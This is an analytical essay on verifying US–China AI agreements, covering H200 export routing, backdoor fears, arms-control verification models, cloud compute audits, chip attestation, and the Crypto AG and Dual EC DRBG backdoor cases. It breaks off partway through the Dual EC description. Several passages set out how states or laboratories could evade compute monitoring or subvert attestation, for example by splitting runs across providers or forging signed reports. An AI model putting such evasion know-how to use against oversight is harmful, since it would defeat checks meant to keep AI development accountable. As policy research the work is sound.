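The H200 is a full-strength chip from the same generation as the H100. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell the H200 to China and began to judge each one separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One of the conditions was that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chip's "performance and security", according to the bureau's press release.

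TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the department still presumes it will refuse applications to ship the same chips to China from anywhere else. A licensed chip therefore has to go from Taiwan to the United States and pass a test before it can be shipped to China. The US government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chip enters the country, and so receives a share of the proceeds.

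*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, says these conditions increased Chinese fears that somebody might tamper with the chips or install a backdoor. It also objects on principle that China could seem to recognise Washington's authority to set the rules of the supply chain by accepting tests that only the United States conducts. This second objection would apply even if nobody tampered with the chips.

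It is unclear how much the detour adds to American power. A laboratory can't rewire a finished chip, but it could swap a component on the circuit board, record each chip's identity to recognise it later, or load altered firmware if it had Nvidia's approval key. If Washington can compel Nvidia to cooperate, however, it can do most of this at the design stage, where a buyer would be less likely to notice. The stop in the United States matters more if Nvidia is honest and unwilling to cooperate, because it gives an intelligence agency a chance to reach the chips without the company's help.

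Sending H200s through a laboratory also separates the chips bound for China from the others. Nvidia argues that a backdoor would endanger hospitals and radar everywhere. That argument is good for a chip sold around the world, but much weaker for the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, or for a batch of H200s known to be going to China. An agreement could address this by letting each side pick chips at random from ordinary stock after manufacture. A supplier who wanted to alter Chinese chips would then have to alter American ones too.

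### How many H200s reached China

Few H200 chips reached China for most of the year. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

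Beijing loosened its own restrictions in August and began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the chips that reached the mainland went to those two companies, and that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run the rest.

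By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, roughly a tenth of what Washington would let them buy.

On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and that its forecast included no such sales. It had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

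At about $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, so either most of the stockpile in Hong Kong is unsold or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believe. But $2.4 billion in one quarter is hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders. Chinese companies seem to have been more willing to buy the chips than their government was to allow the imports.

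### Does lack of control lead to refusal?

The case for expecting China to reject American-controlled equipment is roughly that the state whose firms make the equipment could use it to spy on the buyer, or could shut it down. On this argument, the buyer refuses the equipment because it cannot rule out these risks and could lose more than it would gain.

It is fairly clear that the United States could gain access to the chips, because Nvidia controls the firmware and is subject to American law. There is no public evidence on whether the United States has ever done this with a chip sold to China, but a cautious buyer would plan for the possibility that it could.

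China can't rule out a backdoor in a finished chip. Even if Nvidia had given the regulator every design file it had, Chinese engineers could not have shown that the chips in their racks matched the files. But an operator can make a backdoor less useful by keeping the machines off outside networks, so that no remote command arrives and no stolen data leaves. The Ministry of State Security's advice included watching for abnormal traffic. Isolation wouldn't stop a fault set to appear on a certain date, and it is impractical for a cloud service with millions of customers, but it would remove much of the danger for a laboratory training a secret model.

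The argument's weakness is its comparison of loss and benefit, which comes out differently for different buyers. Let B be the value of the American chip over the next best one the buyer could get, L the loss if the United States used its access, and p the chance that it would. Buying makes sense if B is greater than p × L, that is, if p is less than B/L. Suppose the American chips are worth an extra $10 million to both an online retailer and a weapons laboratory. A retailer that stands to lose $100 million should buy if it puts the chance of hostile use below 10 per cent, while a laboratory that stands to lose $10 billion should buy only if it puts the chance below 0.1 per cent. The two could therefore make opposite choices even if they agreed on how trustworthy Nvidia is.

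This calculation fits China's behaviour better than a general refusal does. The government warned most strongly against using H20s in sensitive work, and later let internet companies have a limited number of H200s. The calculation also explains why companies kept ordering. A company counts only its own loss if its chips stop working, while the government has to consider every large company's chips stopping in the same week, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan.

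B also depends on the alternatives to Nvidia's chips. As Huawei's chips improve, China gives up less by refusing Nvidia's, so it could become less willing to accept American equipment even if its suspicions stayed the same.

### Domestic chips and trade leverage

Security may not have been China's main motive. Trump said in May that China had held back from buying H200s because "they want to develop their own". Chinese chips accounted for more than 41 per cent of AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. If the government wants that share to rise, it has good reason to make American chips look dangerous.

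The limits on H200 imports fit this explanation well. If a chip contains a backdoor for spying, 10,000 of them in ByteDance's data centres could expose much the same secrets as 100,000. Limiting the number therefore does little against espionage, but it does a lot to preserve a market for Huawei and to reduce how much computing power China would lose if American support stopped. The notices of August 2025, by contrast, distinguished between uses, as one would expect from a government worried about spying. Beijing's motives may well have shifted between the two episodes as its own industry grew.

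Fudan University objects that Trump's account mistakes the effect for the cause, because it leaves out the licensing conditions and reviews that made the American chips unattractive. The objection has some merit. Within about four months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it and then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. That gave Chinese companies a reason to want another supplier even if they didn't believe the chips had backdoors. Promoting domestic chips is partly a way to escape American control, so evidence of industrial policy doesn't necessarily count against a fear of that control.

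A third possible explanation is that China wanted leverage in trade talks. The summons came during those talks, when Chinese authorities were already conducting an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, and a regulator can easily drop a summons. Chinese opinion had also soured on the H20 after American officials publicly described it as only a fourth-best chip. But Beijing was still holding H200s in Hong Kong in November, after the leaders had met twice and agreed on an AI dialogue. If the complaint had been only a source of leverage, Beijing should have dropped it as relations improved. Leverage probably explains the timing of the summons better than it explains the restrictions that followed.

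### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

In the chip disputes, China worried about access that nobody had agreed to. Verification raises a further problem because even an honest check reveals information about the side being checked. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. A check must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the verifier learns how to defeat the other side. If no level of openness does both, the two sides will not reach a deal, even when one would benefit them both.

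Their model makes this precise. Suppose that in each period a prover who cheats has a chance λ of completing the forbidden weapon. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the verifier detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the total value of the deal to both sides beyond what they would get without it, which is the most the verifier can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the prover gains from a successful weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the prover will comply if

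[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, τ must be at least 37.5 per cent. If the forbidden work goes faster and λ rises to 0.3, the minimum increases to about 71 per cent. That is discouraging for AI, where a few months can make a large difference.

There is also a maximum level of openness that the prover will accept. The more the verifier sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below this maximum. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, includes an extension of the model in which both sides may arm, as they could under a US–China agreement, and the main results still hold.

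Control of the equipment narrows the range at both ends. China will accept less openness in its own data centres if it suspects a backdoor, because a check may then reveal more than the two sides agreed. In American data centres, forged reports would make a check less likely to catch cheating, so China will demand more openness there. If Washington could suppress a quarter of the detections, a check would need a nominal 50 per cent chance of detection to achieve the 37.5 per cent in the example. A deal that would work with equipment both sides trusted could fail for this reason alone.

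Coe and Vaynman's example of Iraq shows how a refusal to allow inspections can be misread. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. He had reason to obstruct them, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to bring down his government. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the war in 2003. If China refuses an American-made monitor at a military data centre, Washington could easily make the same mistake.

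States have sometimes avoided the problem by agreeing to less intrusive inspections. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The eventual treaty opened fewer sites and used more limited checks. Handing the inspections to a third party might also help, but only if neither side can infiltrate it, as happened with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

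### Whether AI is too useful to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to find where this trade-off is most severe. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Battleships don't look like cargo ships, so between the world wars the great powers could limit them without inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but such plants are isolated and have few other uses, so governments can let inspectors in without exposing much else.

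Verification is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is in use everywhere, as with cyber weapons. The verifier then has to inspect closely, which exposes a great deal about the inspected state. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They place AI in it and expect attempts to control military AI to meet insurmountable obstacles. They suggest that states limit how others use AI rather than what AI they own. For example, a state might promise not to attack power grids with AI, and its rival would watch for attacks. But the rival would detect a violation only after the damage was done.

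The forecast may be too pessimistic about agreements on chips. It concerns military AI systems whose purpose is hidden in source code, and such systems can be small. A very large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building that satellites can see. It resembles an enrichment plant more than a cyber weapon does, though the same building may also serve banks and hospitals. The theory also assumes that monitoring technology stays the same. A device that reported one fact about a computation and revealed nothing else would expose less without making violations harder to detect, and it might move some uses of AI out of the dead zone. But the party being checked would accept the device only if it believed that nothing else was revealed.

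In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or unrest can lead rivals to risk an agreement, and that those who had expected deception then insist on intensive checks. China's current suspicion of American equipment may not last if the government changes in either country.

### What the chip dispute can predict

China stood to gain much less from the H20 than it would from a treaty. The H20 was a weak chip, and Chinese companies could buy a substitute from Huawei. A treaty would limit American AI and give China the right to check those limits, and China could get neither on its own. It might therefore accept a risk in treaty equipment that it would not accept for a slightly faster processor. It would also have more ways to reduce that risk. The regulator could only ask Nvidia for documents, while treaty negotiators could demand spare units to take apart, a say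 in how the firmware works and Chinese staff at every test.

A treaty would also be harder for China to accept in another respect. As a buyer, China could keep American chips out of its most sensitive computing and let ByteDance take the risk. A treaty would not allow that, because a forbidden project is most likely to be at the sites where China least wants foreign equipment. The government's strict guidance on national security work therefore better indicates how it would treat monitors than its tolerance of H200s at internet companies does.

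A treaty would expose both states, which could make each more careful about what it asks for. The American retreat on missile inspections is an encouraging precedent. But the exposure would be unequal if American firms made the monitors for both countries.

Fudan University's analysis expects China to refuse to accept conditional licences as a substitute for fair market access, but sees it as willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains. It also calls chips the most readily verifiable test of whether each side is sincere in the AI dialogue. If Chinese negotiators think the same way, they will remember in any talks on verification that the H200 was routed through an American laboratory.

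### What American checks would miss

A check built into American chips can monitor only those chips. If Chinese chips were 41 per cent of those shipped in China in 2025, such a check could have covered at most 59 per cent of that year's new supply, and less in practice, because some of the remainder was smuggled. A government that wanted to break the agreement would do the forbidden work on the chips that the check didn't cover. Even at 59 per cent coverage, the check could therefore miss every violation the state had planned, though it might still detect a careless company.

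Computing power matters more than the number of chips, and by that measure the United States is still in a better position. If a Chinese chip does half the work of an American one, Chinese chips with 41 per cent of the total provide about 26 per cent of the computing. But in a country as large as China, that share could be enough for a secret project, and it is likely to grow as Chinese foundries expand.

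If China switched from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones, the United States would lose both signed reports and a way to estimate how many chips exist and who has them. For American-designed chips made by TSMC, it can make that estimate by comparing orders, factory output and export licences. It has no such records for a Huawei chip made by SMIC, China's leading foundry, so an agreement that limited total computing power would need a count from inside Chinese factories.

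American policy contributes to this loss in two ways. Export controls reduce the number of chips in China that American checks could cover, and each new power over exported chips that Congress adds gives China another reason to use its own. Washington will therefore struggle to keep many American chips in China while demanding strong control over them. Having fewer there may be acceptable for export enforcement, which aims to keep advanced chips out of China anyway, but it would be a serious weakness for a treaty.

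The United States would then have to decide how far it could trust chips designed and made in China, as China's regulator had to with Nvidia's H20 in July 2025. Huawei could deny that its chips send false reports and could submit documents, but American engineers would be no better able to match those documents to the hardware than Chinese engineers were with the H20. American officials have also been at least as unwilling to take a Chinese company's word as Beijing was to take Nvidia's. If neither government trusts the other's chips, the evidence will have to come from something outside the chips.

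## Audits of computing in the cloud

Cloud providers record who used the chips in their data centres and for how long, so that they can bill customers. These records provide some evidence that does not come from the chips themselves, and an auditor could read them without accessing the customers' data. In November 2026 the United States began making providers and their suppliers responsible for knowing when a customer is Chinese.

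### What a provider knows about its customers

A provider knows the name on the account and who pays, and with some effort it can find out who owns the customer. It knows which chips it assigned and when. It meters the electricity, and its network equipment measures how much data moves between the chips and how much leaves the building.

These measurements can also help a provider guess what kind of work a customer is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate for a few seconds, exchange results and start again. Their power use and internal traffic rise and fall together, day and night, and little data goes to or from the internet. When a model answers questions from the public, the load is highest while users are awake, and data flows steadily out to the internet. A provider can therefore learn more than satellite images would show, though it might still mistake a large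 weather simulation for a training run. A customer can also obscure the pattern by running pointless calculations in quiet periods.

Billing and traffic records do not show what model the customer is training, on what data or for what purpose, and they may not show who the customer is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre owned by a third company, YTL. In such an arrangement, the data centre's owner may know who its tenant is but not whose work the chips are doing.

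A provider could often read its customers' data because it controls the machines. Contracts usually forbid this, and a customer who doesn't want to rely on a contract can use confidential computing.

### Estimating the size of a training run

An auditor can estimate the total number of operations in a training run, C, from four quantities:

C = N × F × u × t

A run takes N × F × u × t operations, where N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and t is the time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a customer uses 10,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

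The provider knows almost exactly how many chips the customer used and for how long, but has to estimate their utilisation and peak speed. Utilisation in large runs is often between 30 and 50 per cent. An H100 is also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the provider may not know which the customer used. The same billing record could therefore represent anything from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That range is enough to clear the customer of exceeding a limit of 10²⁶, but not to settle a dispute about a limit of 5 × 10²⁵.

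Electricity meters can narrow the range somewhat, because a chip waiting for data draws less power. At full load, 10,000 H100s use about 7 megawatts before cooling. If a customer said its chips had been idle for a month, the meter would show whether this was true.

An auditor can learn little about the model from the total number of operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. About 3 × 10²⁵ operations would train either a model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens or one of 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

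A customer could also split the work between two providers, so that each saw half of it. An auditor with both sets of records could add the halves together if the customer used the same name with both providers. Payments would also leave records. In late November, renting Nvidia's newer B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index in The Business Times. At that price, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $155 million, and a shell company that paid such a bill should attract some attention.

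### Why Chinese laboratories rented chips abroad

Until November 2026, American export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. Shipping an advanced chip to a company headquartered in China required a licence, even if the chip went to a subsidiary in another country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. A data centre in Malaysia or Thailand could therefore rent advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory without a licence. Since the chips never entered China, the laboratory didn't need Beijing's permission to import them either.

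In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese firms, and Kratsios called this a breach of export rules. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. The accusation is straightforward if Moonshot bought the servers without a licence, but the bureau's old advice makes the case much weaker if Moonshot only rented time on someone else's.

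Renting computing overseas mattered to Moonshot. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will judge each application separately.

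A data centre that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive needs a licence too. One that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". In American export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. The rule therefore directs data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

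Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A laboratory that rented just under that number would need more than three years for the 90-day run in the example above.

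The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that work as one system over a network. If a laboratory rented 700 H100s from each of ten companies, at unconnected sites, every site could be below the threshold even though the laboratory had 7,000 chips in all. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, but could run experiments or serve users on them. Somebody would have to combine the ten companies' records to notice this.

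The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. Providers will find this exemption hard to apply because it depends on what the customer is computing. Traffic patterns may help, but a provider that can't read the data will largely have to rely on what the customer tells it.

The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the shipments are reported. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the reports are due monthly. Morrison Foerster says the party that exports or transfers the chips must submit them.

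### What each government could see

Suppose the Commerce Department licensed a data centre in Malaysia to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese laboratory, on condition that the centre hand over its billing and power records every month. American officials would learn when the laboratory started and stopped a large run, and roughly how big it was. They could use this to predict the release of a new model. In November two people familiar with Z.AI, another Chinese developer, told The Business Times that the company's next flagship model had fallen behind schedule. An auditor with good usage records might notice such a delay without an informant.

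The officials still could not see the laboratory's computing inside China, whether on domestic or imported chips. The rule could also reduce what they see of rented chips, because a laboratory that cannot get a licensed provider will look for one that asks fewer questions or use Huawei's chips in China. For verification, a licence that comes with records is therefore more useful than a refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could partly replace sweeping bans, which would also let American companies sell more.

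As far as is publicly known, China has no comparable view of American laboratories. The laboratories train their models mainly on American chips in data centres that American companies run, and Chinese law gives Beijing no power to demand those companies' records. Chinese officials can read building permits and securities filings and look at satellite images, but they could not learn from these who used which chips in a given month.

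American companies can monitor how Chinese laboratories use American models. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training its model on the answers of an American one. The company running the American model can study the queries it receives. Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they get no such record of how Americans use them.

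A mutual audit would have to give China the same records about American laboratories, and those records would come from companies subject to American law. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so Google would be keeping the records used to audit it. A provider could send China a daily cryptographic commitment to its usage records, which would reveal any later changes, but the records might be false from the start. An American auditor would have the same problem with Alibaba's records of what Chinese laboratories do in its data centres.

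### How confidential computing would check a model

Billing records cannot show whether a model passed a safety test. Checking that requires a machine to process the laboratory's secret data, and confidential computing is meant to let it do so without any person seeing the data.

Suppose an American laboratory rents Nvidia chips, and an agreement requires its new model to pass a Chinese test of how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory won't reveal the model's weights, and China won't reveal its questions because the laboratory could train the model to answer them wrongly. The two sides first write a program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Each side reads the program and computes its hash.

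The next steps take place in the machine. Its security starts from the root of trust, the private key and the small amount of circuitry that the maker built into the chip. When the chip starts, fixed code in that circuitry computes the hash of the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then does the same for its successor. The chip combines these hashes into one value, called a measurement:

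mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the i-th piece of software and H is the hash function. The last piece is the test program. Changing any piece or the order in which the pieces run changes the final measurement.

China then sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs that number together with its final measurement and a temporary public key, whose matching private key exists only in the chip's protected memory. This signed message is the attestation. As in a location check, the random number stops the laboratory from reusing an old signature.

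So far, China knows only that someone's key produced the signature. To connect the key to a real chip, China needs a certificate, a statement signed by Nvidia that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. China also checks Nvidia's list of withdrawn certificates and compares the measurement with the value that genuine firmware and the agreed program should produce. The laboratory makes the same checks. In many servers, the main processor comes from Intel or AMD and needs its own attestation, so China might have to rely on two American companies.

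If everything matches, the laboratory encrypts its weights and China encrypts its questions, both with the temporary public key. They can be decrypted only inside the protected memory. The program runs the test and signs the result. It can also release a hash of the weights, so that China can later check that the model the laboratory offers to the public is the one that passed.

### Which steps depend on the maker

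The two sides can write the program and choose the random number without the maker's help. The other steps rely on it.

| Step | Depends on the maker? | What the maker, or a government able to compel it, could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the test program | No | Nothing |
| Root of trust | Yes | Keep a copy of the private key and sign from another machine |
| Measuring the software | Yes | Approve firmware that reports the expected value while running something else |
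| Signing the attestation | Yes, except for the random number | Design circuits that sign a false measurement on command |
| Checking certificates | Yes | Certify a chip that does not exist, or withdraw a real chip's certificate |
| Releasing the result | Yes | Read the weights or the questions, or turn a "fail" into a "pass" |

China could reduce its dependence on the certificates by recording every chip's public key when the laboratory installs it. Nvidia could not invent extra chips after that, though it could still use copies of the keys it had already issued. The two sides could also agree to ignore any certificate withdrawals after a certain date. But makers withdraw certificates for good reasons, such as when an attacker has extracted a key, and the two sides would then have to keep relying on chips they knew to be unsafe.

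Withdrawal of chip certificates is a particular risk when a Chinese prover uses American chips. If Nvidia withdrew the certificates of chips in a Chinese data centre, their attestations would fail, and an honest prover might appear to be refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could count such a refusal as a violation in itself, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement with this clause would need to excuse failures caused by the chip maker.

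### Why a company can accept this and a rival state may not

A bank that stores customer records in the cloud can use confidential computing to keep the cloud provider from reading them. The bank still has to trust Nvidia, which makes the chips, but Nvidia has no conflict with the bank and would lose a great deal of business if it cheated. This arrangement is reasonable for the bank and better than having to trust both companies.

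The bargain looks much worse to China in the test described above. An American company would be vouching to China for an American laboratory, and the American government could compel them both. If the laboratory were Chinese and used the same chips, China would have to load its own model's weights into a machine whose maker is under American law. Using Huawei's chips would only shift these problems to the United States, and neither side could confirm that a finished chip was trustworthy by examining it. People with physical access to machines have also defeated protections of this kind, and in most data centres the prover would have that access every day.

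The certificates still have some value between rivals. If Nvidia is honest and the American government does not interfere with it, they stop a laboratory from cheating, whether alone or with a cloud provider's help. China would have to judge how likely the American government is to protect a violator. The government may be fairly unlikely to protect an ordinary company that quietly exceeded a limit, but China should expect it to protect a secret military project.

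### Attestation as one layer among several

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and attestation belongs to just one of them. They think each layer could provide meaningful evidence by itself once fully developed, and a cheater would have to get past all six.

The benefit of an extra layer depends on how independent it is of the others, so it helps China most when a different supplier makes it. Suppose attestation would catch a given violation half the time, network taps (devices that copy traffic between chips) half the time and whistleblowers one time in five. If the three fail independently, the chance of missing the violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. But if American companies also made the taps, and Washington could make both kinds of equipment give clean reports, China could rely only on whistleblowers, and the chance of missing the violation would rise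 to 80 per cent.

Each layer of verification gives the verifier another chance to catch a violation, but it also adds equipment that might leak the prover's secrets. If the chip features, the taps and the sensors each had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden way to send data out, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 14 per cent. A state that cares more about protecting its own models than about catching its rival could reasonably prefer fewer layers.

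Much of the technical work also remains undone. Baker and colleagues call for open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and protection against tampering, and then for leading chip makers to adopt them. Adoption may be harder than design, because Nvidia would have to put circuits approved by Chinese engineers into its main products. Researchers also need a way to confirm what a chip's software is computing when the prover has tried to disguise it. Until there is substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the features inside the chips and the devices outside them.

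Limiting what leaves the machine would help prevent leaks even before anyone solves these problems. If the only outside connection carries one "pass" or "fail" for each test, a backdoor can send out very little of a model's weights. But somebody has to make sure no other connection exists, which is one reason to run such tests in a building that both sides control.

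## Earlier disputes over foreign equipment and standards

Governments had to decide whether to trust foreign security equipment long before AI chips existed. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps write encryption standards, almost certainly built a backdoor into a standard called Dual EC DRBG. Numbers that the NSA supplied for another standard drew suspicion for decades but now appear harmless. British inspectors found serious faults in telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei but did not blame the Chinese state for them. These four cases cannot show how common secret access is, because nobody can count undiscovered backdoors, but they give a fair idea of what inspection can establish.

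### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. Miller (2020) told the story in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, using classified CIA and German histories. The Daily Herald also ran the article, under the title *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

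A cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of characters that should look random, and mixes it with the message. In the 1960s an NSA analyst realised that an electronic machine could produce a stream that seemed random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA then designed all the inner workings of Crypto's first all-electronic model, the H-460 of 1967. The weakened design could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds, but the agency still had to intercept the messages, because the machine did not secretly transmit anything.

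Crypto AG made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else. Its customers included Iran, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. At times during the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

China and the Soviet Union never bought the machines because they suspected, correctly, that the company had Western ties. Their refusal kept their own messages safe from this operation, but Miller reports that American spies still learned a great deal about both countries by reading the messages of other governments that used the machines.

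Evidence against the company built up slowly. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described intercepted Libyan messages, and Iran, which knew that Libya used the same machines, grew more suspicious of its own. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. Press investigations followed, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran resumed buying almost at once. The BND, fearing exposure, sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Firm public proof came only in 2020, when journalists obtained the two agencies' histories.

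After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina believed that its Crypto machines had exposed its communications to Britain. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who was secretly working with the NSA, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an older speech scrambler and told the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. Assurances from a supplier's expert are worth little if the buyer has nobody who can check them.

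Switzerland did have such people, and it also had an informant. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), Crypto's former head of research told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The army's signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. The office found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and the user manual, which could have resulted from tampering or poor documentation. In 1983 it concluded that it could neither prove nor finally refute the charge.

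The BND's history helps explain the result. The two agencies wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would pass for mistakes if anyone found them. An inspector learns little from a clean result if the designer can hide weaknesses this well. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a machine is rigged. If an examination would expose half of all rigged machines, a clean result lowers the buyer's estimate to 33 per cent. If it would expose only one in ten, the estimate falls only to 47 per cent.

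Crypto's own engineers got much further than the signals office. Two of them, Jürg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, became convinced they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of scrambled text with the original. They had the full design, years of experience with the products and time to run their own tests. Another engineer had apparently repaired the machines in Syria without permission, and the NSA noticed when Syrian diplomatic traffic suddenly became unreadable.

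The Swiss committee also thinks access mattered. It assumes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, whose officials could examine the machines and even influence their design. In the English summary in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the committee adds that such access is possible only with suppliers that develop and build their equipment in Switzerland.

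Buying from a domestic company did not guarantee secure equipment either. The same page identifies a second Swiss company, Omnisec, that sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies. The committee had also seen a fact sheet in 2007 showing that many makers of encryption devices built weaknesses into the products they sold to some customers, and that American and allied intelligence agencies were behind the practice. Crypto AG was therefore probably less unusual than its fame suggests.

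The case also weakens the idea that a US–China agreement could rely on a neutral country's firm to make the verification equipment. Customers trusted Crypto AG partly because it was Swiss, and the committee warns that a foreign intelligence service might want to operate through a Swiss company because of this reputation. From 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence knew who owned Crypto AG and used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself. A neutral supplier would help only if both sides could watch it design and manufacture the equipment.

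### Dual EC DRBG

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers produce them with a random-number generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. Dual EC DRBG was one of four generators that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2006. The NSA had promoted it, although it was far slower than the others.

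The generator uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding n copies of a point P together gives another point, written nP. Computing nP is quick even when n is enormous, but no practical method is publicly known for finding n from P and nP.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q, which everybody could see. The generator also holds a secret number, s, and each round goes as follows:

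1. Compute sP and take its horizontal coordinate as the new value of s.
2. Compute sQ with this new s, and output its horizontal coordinate without the first 16 bits.

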